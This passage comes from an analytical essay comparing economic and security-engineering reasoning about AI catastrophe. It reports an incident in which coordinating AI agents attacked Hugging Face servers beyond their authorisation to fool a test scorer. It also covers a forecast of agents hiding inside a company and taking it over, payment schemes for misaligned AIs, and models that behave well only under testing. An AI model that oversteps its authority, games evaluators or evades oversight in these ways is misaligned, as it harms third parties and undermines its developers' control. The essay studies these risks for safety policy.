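The agents often recognised that they were doing something they shouldn't. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Such thoughts very rarely stopped them. However, Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter account of the investigation, says that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool the scorer.

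The agents' motive made little difference to Hugging Face, which had to defend its servers either way, but it matters more for predicting what will happen next. If agents attack other companies only to pass a test, developers can reduce the danger by setting tests that agents can solve honestly. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way. An agent with a lasting goal of its own might behave well in every test and wait to pursue it. The incident demonstrates the first problem and is weaker evidence of the second.

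Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, is more alarmed. Six months earlier, researchers knew of cheating in which a single agent might edit the tests it had to pass. She thinks the attack is more than halfway from that to an AI takeover. The agents made little effort to hide from people, but she thinks they easily could have if they had been trying to fool people rather than the scorer. In her worst case, a later group of agents hides inside an AI company, recruits newer models and gradually takes control of the company's work. This is a forecast about agents with different aims, so the July evidence can't confirm it. But a security engineer would ask which safeguards depended on the aims the July agents had.

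OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most weren't involved. But of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part. An average over all the agents would hide how much their behaviour depended on whether they could communicate.

The agents' cooperation is also hard to predict from individual incentives. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any agents using the others' discoveries while contributing nothing, though an economist would expect some to do so. Some agents even agreed to risk failing their own exercises so that others could learn about the scorer.

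### Paying a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI that is treated as an adversary might still accept a bargain. In June 2026 Forethought, a research organisation, published *Risk-Averse AIs*, which takes a middle position between worst-case and equilibrium reasoning. It proposes training AIs to prefer a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, and then paying them for their work. If an AI turned out to be misaligned, it would have something to lose by rebelling.

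If the AI values money by its square root, the sure $40 is worth √40, or about 6.3. The gamble, a 50% chance of $100, is worth 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5, although its average payout is $50. The AI should therefore take the $40, and it would prefer any certain sum above $25 to the gamble.

But square-root utility wouldn't make a rebellion cheap to prevent. If an AI has an even chance of seizing all the world's resources and gets nothing if it fails, a certain payment has to exceed a quarter of those resources to compete. *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore recommends a formula in which the value of money has an upper limit:

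*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*)

Here *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars. Several hundred dollars gives it nearly all the utility it could have, so owning everything is hardly any better. The table shows roughly how large the offer must be to compete with an even chance of seizing everything.

| How the AI values money | If it is certain of payment | If it thinks payment is 51% likely |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | Half of everything | 98% of everything |
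| By its square root | A quarter of everything | 96% of everything |
| By the formula above | $70 | $394 |

Spread over time, $394 comes to about 10 cents a day. An AI 10,000 times less averse to risk would need $3.94 million, which might still be affordable if its work was valuable enough. Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because an AI that cared almost entirely about its first few dollars would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than work for a 51 per cent chance of $394.

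A worst-case reasoner would first object that the plan is meant to insure against training that has produced the wrong goals, yet it relies on the same training to produce the right attitude to risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that risk aversion is a broader target than full alignment and is easier to reward accurately. That may be true, but developers can only test the attitude on gambles they can offer. An AI that takes a guaranteed $40 in a test might choose differently if it had a real chance of seizing everything.

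The AI must also think that payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. If it puts the chance of payment at 51 per cent and the chance of a successful rebellion at 60 per cent, no sum is large enough under the recommended formula, because even unlimited wealth is worth only 1 to it. According to the proposal, extremely powerful AIs might not meet this condition, and it is aimed mainly at the less powerful ones that come before them. Developers would have to judge correctly which kind they had.

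Money also might not buy what the AI wants. The Hugging Face agents were trying to pass a test, and it isn't obvious what they would have done with 10 cents a day. They also helped one another, so an agent deciding whether to rebel might count on hundreds of others and think its chances were better than if it acted alone. Forethought's proposal partly addresses this by paying every running copy of the AI, in case a copy doesn't care what the others receive.

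Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a company's AI is misaligned and would rebel without an offer of wages, and that the offer would dissuade it in three cases out of ten. The chance of a rebellion then falls to 7 per cent, and an economist would probably consider the wages well spent. A security engineer might agree to pay them too, but she wouldn't remove any other safeguard as a result. *Risk-Averse AIs* also recommends keeping the other safeguards.

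## How economists reason about AI catastrophe

Some economists consider an AI catastrophe very unlikely, while others have calculated that it would be worth giving up several per cent of national income to prevent one. Both groups weigh costs against benefits. They disagree mainly about which figures to use and whether earlier technologies are a good guide to those figures.

### Risk at the margin

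Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thought AI no more dangerous than supervolcanoes, asteroids or nuclear war, according to a Bloomberg column of his that Advisor Perspectives (2023) republished. He expected AI to reduce the total danger to humanity, because better science would help people deal with the other threats. He also disliked starting with a probability of doom. People aren't going to stop AI, he argued, so they should ask how to make it safer.

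Economists think at the margin, which means they compare options by what a small change would add. This lets people assess a safety rule without agreeing on the total risk of AI catastrophe. If a rule costs £1 billion and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, it prevents the same amount of expected harm whether the remaining chance is 1 per cent or 20 per cent.

Marginal reasoning is reassuring only if danger rises smoothly as AI improves, so that each new model is slightly more dangerous than the last and people see small disasters before large ones. But suppose that nine models each add 0.1 percentage points to the risk, and the tenth, the first that can evade its developers, adds 10 points. An analyst will judge the tenth model correctly only if she knows it has this ability, and the first nine may give her no sign that it does.

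Cowen's premise that people won't stop AI is a forecast, and whether it is true depends on who is deciding. One company can't stop AI by quitting, but the American and Chinese governments might be able to stop it if they acted together, so for them stopping is one of the options to compare.

Cowen also pointed out that market prices showed no sign that investors expected an AI catastrophe. A trader who expected one could profit by betting that prices would fall in the alarming period beforehand, but few experienced traders were doing so. Most of the pessimists he asked hadn't changed their own investments either.

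A bet on AI catastrophe pays nothing if the catastrophe comes without warning, but a risk of extinction might still show up in interest rates. A lender who sees a 1 per cent chance each year that nobody will be alive to repay her should want about one extra percentage point of interest. But interest rates move that much for many other reasons. Market prices are therefore good evidence that traders don't expect extinction soon, but much weaker evidence that they put the chance of extinction within a decade below several per cent.

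Cowen has also stressed how unpredictable AI's effects are. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that having no idea what will happen doesn't mean that everything will be fine. Cowen therefore needs another premise, and his is that slowing down the printing press or electricity would have been a mistake. How much this supports his view depends on how similar AI is to those technologies.

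On the Cato Institute's podcast *AI* (2026), John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, made a more detailed case for waiting. He said long-run American growth has stayed at around 2 or 3 per cent a year even through the biggest technological changes, so people should expect AI to change the economy slowly and should fix problems as they appear, as they did with aircraft safety. He argued that anyone who wants regulation should first identify a market failure and show that regulation would correct it. He also thought caution could do harm, as when vague fears held back nuclear power for a generation, which in his view made electricity more expensive and climate change worse.

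A plane crash kills the people on one plane and lets engineers make the next one safer, so the comparison doesn't help with an accident that nobody survives. Economists also call this kind of market failure an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. If a company takes a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone to earn $100 billion, its owners risk their firm and their own lives, and eight billion other people bear the rest of the risk. Cochrane could fairly ask for evidence that a company is taking such a risk.

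### Small steps

Robin Hanson, another George Mason economist, spent years arguing with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI might become powerful. Yudkowsky feared that an obscure AI project might improve itself fast enough to take over the world in a weekend. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson, 2019), Hanson recalls replying that this scenario contradicts a huge body of research on economic growth. The vast majority of innovations have been small and spread across many industries and places. Because people share and combine innovations, even the largest have benefited most of the world.

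Hanson allows one exception: humans mostly displaced earlier species that couldn't share innovations well. That exception will worry anyone who thinks AI systems would share discoveries better with one another than with people.

Small steps can also come very quickly. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson's own forecast that, if past trends continue, the world economy will probably go through a transition of about a decade within the next few centuries, after which it might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. An economy that doubles every three months grows by less than 1 per cent a day, but sixteenfold in a year. If a government took two years to pass a law, the law would apply to an economy 256 times as large as the one the government had studied.

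In September 2019, Hanson said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that he thought it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later and money spent now can't be spent then. Suppose a fund earns 5 per cent a year for ten years, after which researchers can study the real systems and get three times as much done per pound. The saved money would achieve nearly five times as much, so waiting is better unless the chance that the money will come too late is at least about 80 per cent.

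That calculation assumes that money spent later can make up for lost time. If a safety method takes ten years to develop, spending twice as much may not produce it in five. Hanson's reason for waiting has also weakened, because researchers now have real incidents to study, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

### Contracts for clever agents

Hanson wrote his 2019 post in reply to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had described a slower catastrophe. Christiano feared that machines would keep getting better at pursuing easily measured goals, such as profit or few complaints to the police, until people no longer had any real influence over where society was going.

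Economists have studied a similar problem for decades, in which a principal hires an agent who has aims of his own and whose work she can't fully observe. Suppose an owner hires a manager for a project that earns £1 million if it succeeds. It has a 60 per cent chance of success if he takes it easy and 80 per cent if he works hard, which he will do only if he expects to earn an extra £20,000 by it. She can't see how hard he works, so she pays a bonus for success. The bonus has to be £100,000, because hard work raises his chance of getting it by only 20 percentage points. She then keeps £720,000 on average, compared with £780,000 if she could watch him. Being unable to watch him costs her £60,000, but she still does better than the £600,000 she would average without a bonus.

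A more capable manager might raise the chance of success to 95 per cent by working hard. He would need a bonus of only about £57,000, and she would keep about £896,000. Hanson says research on agents has not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Most of the models already assume that agents reason perfectly, and the predicted losses are usually modest. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to run the kingdom, and doubts that the child would do worse by choosing more capable people. He thinks anyone who believes AI is radically different should have to explain why.

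One explanation is that an AI might have options that the models leave out. If the manager could move the whole £1 million into his own account and get away with it, no bonus that the owner could pay out of the project would stop him. She would have to rely on auditors and the police. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* cites a well-known result by the economist Gabriel Carroll that paying the agent a fixed share of the output is the best contract when the principal doesn't know everything the agent could do. The proof assumes that none of the unknown actions can severely harm the principal.

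Hanson's list of things that make agents harder to manage includes hidden actions, hidden information and easy coordination among agents. OpenAI's agents coordinated in the Hugging Face attack. An economist could therefore expect trouble from such agents without assuming that intelligence makes agents worse.

### Asking for a model

In a 2023 podcast interview, Cowen complained that people who expected AI to destroy humanity had never produced a model of how it would happen. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes him as saying that he had asked many well-informed people and "there isn't a single model done". Covid and climate change have many models, so people can examine and argue about the assumptions and test the results against data.

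This is a reasonable demand, because readers can miss a weak step in a story told in words. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, each with an 80 per cent chance given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all six is about 26 per cent. If each has a 60 per cent chance instead, the chance of all six is less than 5 per cent. Someone reading only the story might not notice how much the overall chance depends on the chance of each step. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had published a model of this kind, though one reader discussing Cowen's challenge doubted that Cowen would like it.

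Another reader built a simple model in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then rapidly worse once they can deceive people faster than people can check them. He sent it to Cowen and reported that they agreed it was "cool, but not actual evidence". Expressing an argument as a formula can make it clearer, but doesn't show that its assumptions are true.

Another reply in the same discussion gave the example of a forecaster ten million years ago trying to model the danger that the descendants of chimpanzees posed to the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, and a sloth could have crushed a chimpanzee. Trends in sloth deaths wouldn't have helped, and the forecaster would have had to speculate about weapons that didn't exist. The example shows that a danger can be real before anyone can model it, but it doesn't help identify which of the many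 dangers nobody can model are real.

If the lack of a tested model is a reason to doubt the pessimists, it is also a reason to doubt Cowen's claim that AI will probably make people safer. He admits in his column that there is no scientific way to measure whether AI raises or lowers the total risk, and says he would choose a world with more intelligence and science.

### A machine that can do any job

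Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that learning economics makes people worse at thinking about future AI. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), he considers AI that can do whatever ambitious adults can, such as founding companies, doing research and learning to operate unfamiliar robots. Economists usually divide the inputs to production into labour, which people supply, and capital, such as machinery. Such an AI would be machinery, but it would act like a workforce. Byrnes thinks that calling it capital makes people imagine something like an injection-moulding machine, which could not start a business or take over a country.

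Byrnes's next complaint is about equilibrium. Suppose a robot worker costs £50,000 to build and earns £60,000 a year. In an ordinary market, companies would build more robots until competition reduced the earnings or shortages raised the cost. But economists also believe that extra workers don't use up a fixed supply of work, and that many products get cheaper as factories make more of them. Byrnes combines these beliefs. If the robots keep earning £60,000 and each doubling of their number cuts the cost by a fifth, a robot costs about £16,000 after five doublings, and building another is more profitable than it was at the start.

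Byrnes also criticizes economists for relying on GDP, the standard measure of an economy's output, because a cheap invention can transform people's lives while adding little to it. Byrnes's other complaint is that they assume trade is the best option for both sides. Textbooks show that each side does better by trading than by leaving the other alone, but a much stronger side may do better still by killing the weaker one and taking what it has.

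A reader who defended the economists replied that a market can balance supply and demand at each moment while prices and quantities keep changing, and that economists are used to this. Chips or electricity might also run short. Byrnes answered that companies would find ways to do without whatever was scarce, but agreed that growth couldn't be infinitely fast. His claim that there is "no equilibrium" therefore seems too strong, but he can still make the more modest claim that today's price for such an AI would be a poor guide to next year's.

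The point about killing and taking is harder to dismiss. Economists can include theft in their models, as Herley did when he worked out which bank accounts were worth attacking, but they have to list it among the possible actions first. An economist who leaves it out makes the same mistake as the bank that failed to imagine a customer with a card encoder.

### Trading growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, used a standard economic model to ask how much risk of extinction people should accept for the sake of growth. In the simplest version of the model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), using advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but also brings a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Let *g* be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk, *c* consumption per person (equal to 1 today) and *u* utility, with death counted as zero. People choose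 the number of years *T* that gives the highest expected utility:

e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(e^(*gT*))

The first part is the chance of surviving *T* years and the second is the utility of the consumption that survivors enjoy. One more year of AI adds 10 per cent to consumption. The expected loss is the 1 per cent risk multiplied by the value of what people would lose. American agencies' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times a year's consumption. The expected loss is therefore equivalent to 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the gain, so people should carry on. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

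How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion, or γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Extinction risk accepted |
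|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, all three answers become zero. The risk is then as bad as losing 12 per cent of consumption, which is more than the 10 per cent gain, so people should not use the AI at all. Jones says that his two risk figures are "completely made up". The model can't determine whether to build AI, but it shows that a small disagreement about the risk can change the answer from forty years to none.

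When γ is 2, Jones's numbers imply that life today has a utility of 6 and life with infinite consumption has a utility of 7. People should therefore reject any gamble on infinite consumption with more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction. When γ is 3 the limit is one in thirteen, and when γ is 1 there is no limit. The caution here comes from a limit on how much people can gain, rather than from an unlimited loss as in Weitzman's theorem.

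Jones found an exception when AI also helps people live longer. Much larger risks could then be acceptable, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does. Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years, values each year equally and thinks AI would extend that to 80. On that basis alone, she should accept up to a 50 per cent chance of immediate death.

The simple model also makes refusing AI look worse than it would be, because it assumes no growth without AI. Ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would multiply consumption by 55 in about 200 years. Tom Houlden extended Jones's model in a post for effective altruists, *'The AI Dilemma'*, to consider a pause before using AI. In 2025 he corrected an error in his code and reported that a pause was the best choice under some of his assumptions.

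### How much to spend and how fast to adopt

In a second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), Jones assumed that people will develop AI and asked how much they should pay to make it safer. He started with Covid, which threatened to kill roughly 0.3 per cent of Americans. They responded by reducing economic activity, giving up about 4 per cent of GDP. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

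Jones's main example has a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the next decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a sum equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He calculated that people should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, or 8.3 per cent if the risk is half as large. The average across many simulations with different assumptions was more than 8 per cent, and in most cases spending at least 1 per cent was worthwhile, even without counting future generations. The right amount was zero where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

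These percentages seem too high for the risks Jones attached to them. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years comes to nearly 1.6 years' GDP. That is more than the $100,000 per person he says it would be worth paying to remove the entire risk, yet by his formula the spending would remove only a third of the risk. In the March 2025 draft, Jones seems to measure the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods, which makes safety look ten times as valuable as it should. If so, 15.8 per cent is the right answer for a 10 per cent risk and 8.3 per cent for a 5 per cent risk, and with a 1 per cent risk and his other assumptions unchanged, people should spend nothing.

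His case for heavy spending would then depend on the risk being larger. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Spending could also be worthwhile at a 1 per cent risk if it were more effective than he assumed. Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, even without any special concern for the distant future, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

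Caution can also mean delay. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who showed that delaying the adoption of a transformative technology can be best if some of its harm is irreversible. In an invented example, a technology has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and bringing in £100 billion, of which £5 billion comes in the first year. Otherwise it causes £200 billion of permanent harm. Adopting it now is worth £40 billion on average (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200). If a year's research would reveal whether it is safe, waiting is worth £76 billion (0.8 × 95), because people could reject the technology if it were harmful. But if they could undo the harm after a year, at a total cost of £10 billion, adopting now would be worth £78 billion, more than waiting.

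Waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime, and Cochrane might say that they learn about a technology mostly by using it. For a medical device, a small trial could settle the disagreement over whether to wait, but a trial is less useful if an AI becomes dangerous only when it is powerful or widely used.

### Whether training makes the difference

The split doesn't follow disciplines closely. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists, but their view is much closer to Cochrane's than to Yudkowsky's. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They reject policies designed around a sudden superintelligence and prefer policies that make society better at absorbing shocks.

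Some economists are as worried about AI as any security engineer. In *The economics of AI apocalypse*, Pethokoukis discusses a paper on existential risk by Jakub Growiec of the Warsaw School of Economics, and interprets it as a call to stop developing AI altogether. Several economists also agreed with Byrnes in replies to his post. One, a professor who called himself a doomer, said his colleagues usually assumed, without saying so, that AI would always be a tool that people use.

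In July 2026 sixteen Nobel laureates joined other economists and AI researchers in signing a short statement, announced in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). It said that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. Acemoglu signed it, and so did Cowen, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The statement mentions job losses but not extinction, so signing it is compatible with Cowen's 2023 column. But anyone who takes the statement seriously can't rely on AI changing the economy as slowly as earlier technologies did.

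In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave much higher estimates of extinction risk than experienced general forecasters did.

Byrnes bases his claim about economics courses on conversations with economists and on their writing. He offers no evidence that the courses caused their views. One reader objected that scepticism about superintelligence is common across universities, and Byrnes agreed that many computer scientists and neuroscientists make similar mistakes. He still thought that training contributed in some cases, because economists learn that certain things don't happen in real economies and then treat any scenario that includes those things as absurd. But he conceded that he might be wrong about why particular economists hold their views.

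Economics might also attract people who already doubt dramatic predictions. Suppose 40 per cent of the students who choose economics and 20 per cent of those who choose computer science are sceptical about AI catastrophe before they start. Graduates of the two subjects would differ even if no course changed anyone's mind. Differences in knowledge could also produce a gap, since economists know more about how slowly companies adopt inventions and computer scientists know more about what AI systems can do. Researchers could separate these explanations by surveying the same students before and after their degrees, or by comparing applicants who narrowly won a place on an economics course with those who narrowly missed one.

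## How to tell which standard fits a question

When a security engineer says that a thief could empty a bank's accounts, she is giving the bank a requirement to meet, without estimating how likely the theft is. An economist's claim that thieves won't find the accounts worth attacking is a forecast, so a thief whose costs or motives she misjudged could still rob the bank.

People often mistake one of these statements for the other. Those who called the chip-and-PIN research alarmist were objecting to a forecast the researchers hadn't made. Ignoring a danger because nobody can quantify it is also a mistake. Farber's *Uncertainty* (2011) criticised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for refusing to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental impact statements for nuclear facilities on the grounds that nobody could quantify the risk. Engineers can work out what a reactor building would withstand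 without knowing how likely an attack is, but they need at least a rough probability to decide whether a thicker wall is worth the money.

### One decision in numbers

Suppose a company handles 10,000 payments a year, and a flaw in its software sends one payment in a million to the wrong place, losing $100 million each time. The chance of a loss in any year is about 1 per cent, so the expected loss is about $1 million a year. If a supplier offers to guarantee against the flaw for $5 million a year, the company should refuse, because the guarantee costs five times the expected loss.

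Now let *q* be the chance that someone finds the flaw this year and triggers it on purpose. If the company can suffer only one such loss a year, its expected loss in millions of dollars is

100 × [1 − 0.99 × (1 − *q*)] = 1 + 99*q*

This reaches 5 when *q* is about 4 per cent, and above that the guarantee is worth buying. The company only needs to know whether *q* is above or below that level. The flaw's rarity hardly affects the answer. If accidents were a thousand times rarer, the break-even chance would rise only to 5 per cent.

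| Change to the example | Yearly chance of an attack at which the company should pay |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Accidents are a thousand times rarer | 5% |
| The safeguard prevents only half of the losses | 9% |
| An attacker strikes three times before anyone notices | 1.3% |
| The $5 million is a single payment that lasts ten years | Any, since accidents alone justify it |

Regulators call this break-even analysis. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) gives the example of a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Officials should adopt it even if they can't say which benefits are likely, because even the lowest exceeds the cost. By the same reasoning, they shouldn't ban a technology that has costs of $500 million and benefits of at least $600 million.

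The method fails when the ranges overlap too much. The payments company's advisers can stop arguing and buy the guarantee if they put *q* between 6 and 20 per cent, but they need another way to decide if they put it between 1 and 20 per cent.

### When to distrust the average

The company has to think about *q* because someone could choose when to trigger the flaw. One test for this is whether the failure rate would change if everyone read a full description of the flaw. Publishing the cash-machine trick would have raised the rate by attracting more thieves, whereas publishing a bridge's weak points wouldn't make the wind any more likely to damage it.

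It also matters whether the attacker chooses before or after seeing the defence. If one of a building's ten doors is unlocked, a thief who has to pick a door in advance gets in one time in ten, but a thief who can try them all gets in every time. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris similarly distinguished a misaligned AI, which would look for weaknesses, from the training process, which would not.

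Averages are most useful for losses that people can recover from. Suppose an investor can make a bet once a year that doubles her stake nine times in ten and otherwise loses all of it. If she stakes everything each year for 20 years, her average result is about 127,000 times her starting money, but she has an 88 per cent chance of ending up with nothing. Averaging utility instead of money doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If she values money by its square root, she will still take the bet every year, because 0.9 × √2 is about 1.27, which is more than 1. To refuse, she has to treat ruin as much worse than that formula does.

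Many AI accidents are recoverable. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that frequent accidents well short of catastrophe could use up much of what countries gain from AI. He therefore thinks countries should compete on net benefit over time. Suppose two countries could each gain £100 billion a year from AI. One starts now and loses £40 billion a year to accidents and misuse, while the other starts two years later and loses £20 billion a year. The late starter draws level eight years from now. An analyst can find this by adding up ordinary gains and losses, without looking for the worst case.

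Jackson draws on Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, no matter how good their safety devices are. If he was right, spending the whole budget on prevention would be a mistake, because people also need to be able to recover from accidents.

Recovery is harder when many failures happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies like the one in the example against accidents and can afford five claims a year. If the accidents are independent, it gets more than five claims in about one year out of 1,900. If the companies all use the same software and always fail together, it gets 100 claims in one year out of 100. Either way, claims average $100 million a year. Companies that build their products on the same AI model share its faults, so they may also fail together. Jackson thinks resilience matters more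 as AI incidents become more likely to spread.

Past data help only if they cover the danger in question. The payments company can learn from its records how often accidents happen, but little about attacks. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly chance of an attack is below 4 per cent, it would need about 74 years without one, and attackers would have to stay the same throughout. One year without an attack at any of 74 companies would give the same confidence, if the companies were similar enough and their risks were independent.

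Without such data, people rely on habits that John Maynard Keynes described in 1937 and that Sunstein applies to modern risks. They assume that the future will resemble the past, that current prices already reflect what will happen, or that the majority knows best. Cochrane made the first assumption when he predicted that AI would change the economy slowly, and Cowen made the second when he pointed to calm markets. Keynes thought all three were "liable to collapse" when people know very little about the future.

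Treating every possibility as equally likely doesn't solve the problem either, and Sunstein calls it arbitrary. Someone who divides the future into "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" puts the chance of catastrophe at a half. If she then splits "no catastrophe" into stagnation and prosperity, the chance of catastrophe falls to a third, even though she has no new evidence.

The cost of protection can outweigh all these considerations. Designers of cryptography can afford to plan for the worst because a longer key costs almost nothing, but AI safeguards cost more. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covers. If that computing costs $1 billion a year, monitoring adds $200 million, which is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance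 of a $10 billion loss by more than two percentage points. This calculation leaves out the research delays that OpenAI also reported. Even with monitoring, some problems can go undetected.

These considerations can favor different standards. A large asteroid could do permanent damage to the whole world at once, but nobody aims asteroids, and astronomers can estimate how often they hit. An expected-value calculation is therefore reasonable, as long as it counts the full loss.

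### Schneier, Sunstein and permanent harm

In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, Schneier (2010) recalls that when a panel of security experts at a conference had to name their nightmare scenarios, his was "that people keep talking about their nightmare scenarios".

By worst-case thinking, he means imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He objects that this counts the dangers of an action but not its benefits, much as Harsanyi complained that maximin would keep people from crossing the street. It also requires anyone who proposes an action to prove that disaster is impossible. It rewards ignorance, because people can imagine many disasters without knowing much. It can also support either side of an argument. For example, if planes fly near volcanic ash, they might crash, but if they don't fly, organs won't arrive in time for transplants.

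This is consistent with the security mindset that Schneier had praised two years earlier, since an engineer can ask how a system might fail without acting as if it will. It also shows that a clever opponent alone doesn't justify planning for the worst. Terrorists can see which targets are protected and choose others, so past attacks are a poor guide to the next one. But no government can protect every railway station and shopping street, so it has to estimate which defences will do the most good, even though its opponents will adapt.

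Schneier also thinks that whoever proposes a change should have to justify it. In disputes about AI, it isn't obvious who that is, because a company that wants to train a much more powerful model and a politician who wants to change the law to stop it are both proposing changes.

His volcano example has the same weakness as Cochrane's comparison with aircraft safety, because officials can correct a bad rule about ash but not a mistake that kills everyone. If only one of two worst cases is irreversible in that way, they don't cancel out. That is a reason to give the irreversible case more weight, but not unlimited weight, because delaying a useful technology can also cause deaths, which are irreversible too.

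In *Maximin* (2020), the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein called maximin "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it would probably make people worse off, but he allowed four exceptions. In two of them, the worst case is either fairly likely or so bad that removing even a tiny chance of it is worth the cost. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already favour removing the worst case in those situations, and maximin adds nothing to the calculation. The other two are when nobody can assign probabilities and when the distribution may have fat tails like those in Weitzman's theorem.

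In his 2024 article, Sunstein also sees problems with using maximin when nobody knows the probabilities. Removing the worst case might be very costly, create unknown dangers or prevent what he calls "miracles". He discusses the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who defends maximin with an example in which one option pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the second option seems sensible. Gardiner would use maximin if Rawls's three conditions hold and the threat is realistic. But deciding whether a threat is realistic requires a rough judgement of how likely it is.

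Rawls's condition that people care little about further gains is hard to meet for a ban on advanced AI, because someone who expects AI to cure major diseases would be giving up far more than Gardiner's extra $50. A modest precaution, such as keeping complete records of what AI agents do, meets the condition more easily because a company loses little by keeping them. Maximin can therefore support particular safeguards even if it can't justify stopping AI altogether.

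### Requiring a safety case

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter standard for the field, under which developers of the most advanced models would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

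Safety cases come from industries where accidents can kill people. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. A safety case, like a cryptographic proof, requires its writer to state a claim and defend it, but someone must still decide how much risk is acceptable.

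Worst-case security reasoning, the stricter standard, suits this kind of training. The Hugging Face agents looked for ways around a check that they believed existed, and hundreds of them acted together. Developers have no record of how a more capable model behaves, and they might not be able to undo the harm if it escaped. OpenAI's proposal, like its "cannot rule out" rule, puts the burden of proof on the company.

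According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines require a member of a different team to look for holes in the safety case and write a dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders from research and safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Suppose three reviewers judge independently and each would spot a dangerous run 60 per cent of the time. The chance that all three miss it is 0.4³, or about 6 per cent. But if each also objects to one safe run in ten, they will block about 27 per cent of safe runs. If all three rely on the same mistaken test result, they may all miss the danger, so an independent dissent could be more useful than another veto.

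The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not a model's later use. The guidelines also call for developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set limits on this, since a model might behave well only during testing.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. Whether a company can sustain such delays depends partly on its competitors.

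### If one developer stops

Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, did not depend on what competitors did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. Anthropic cited a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

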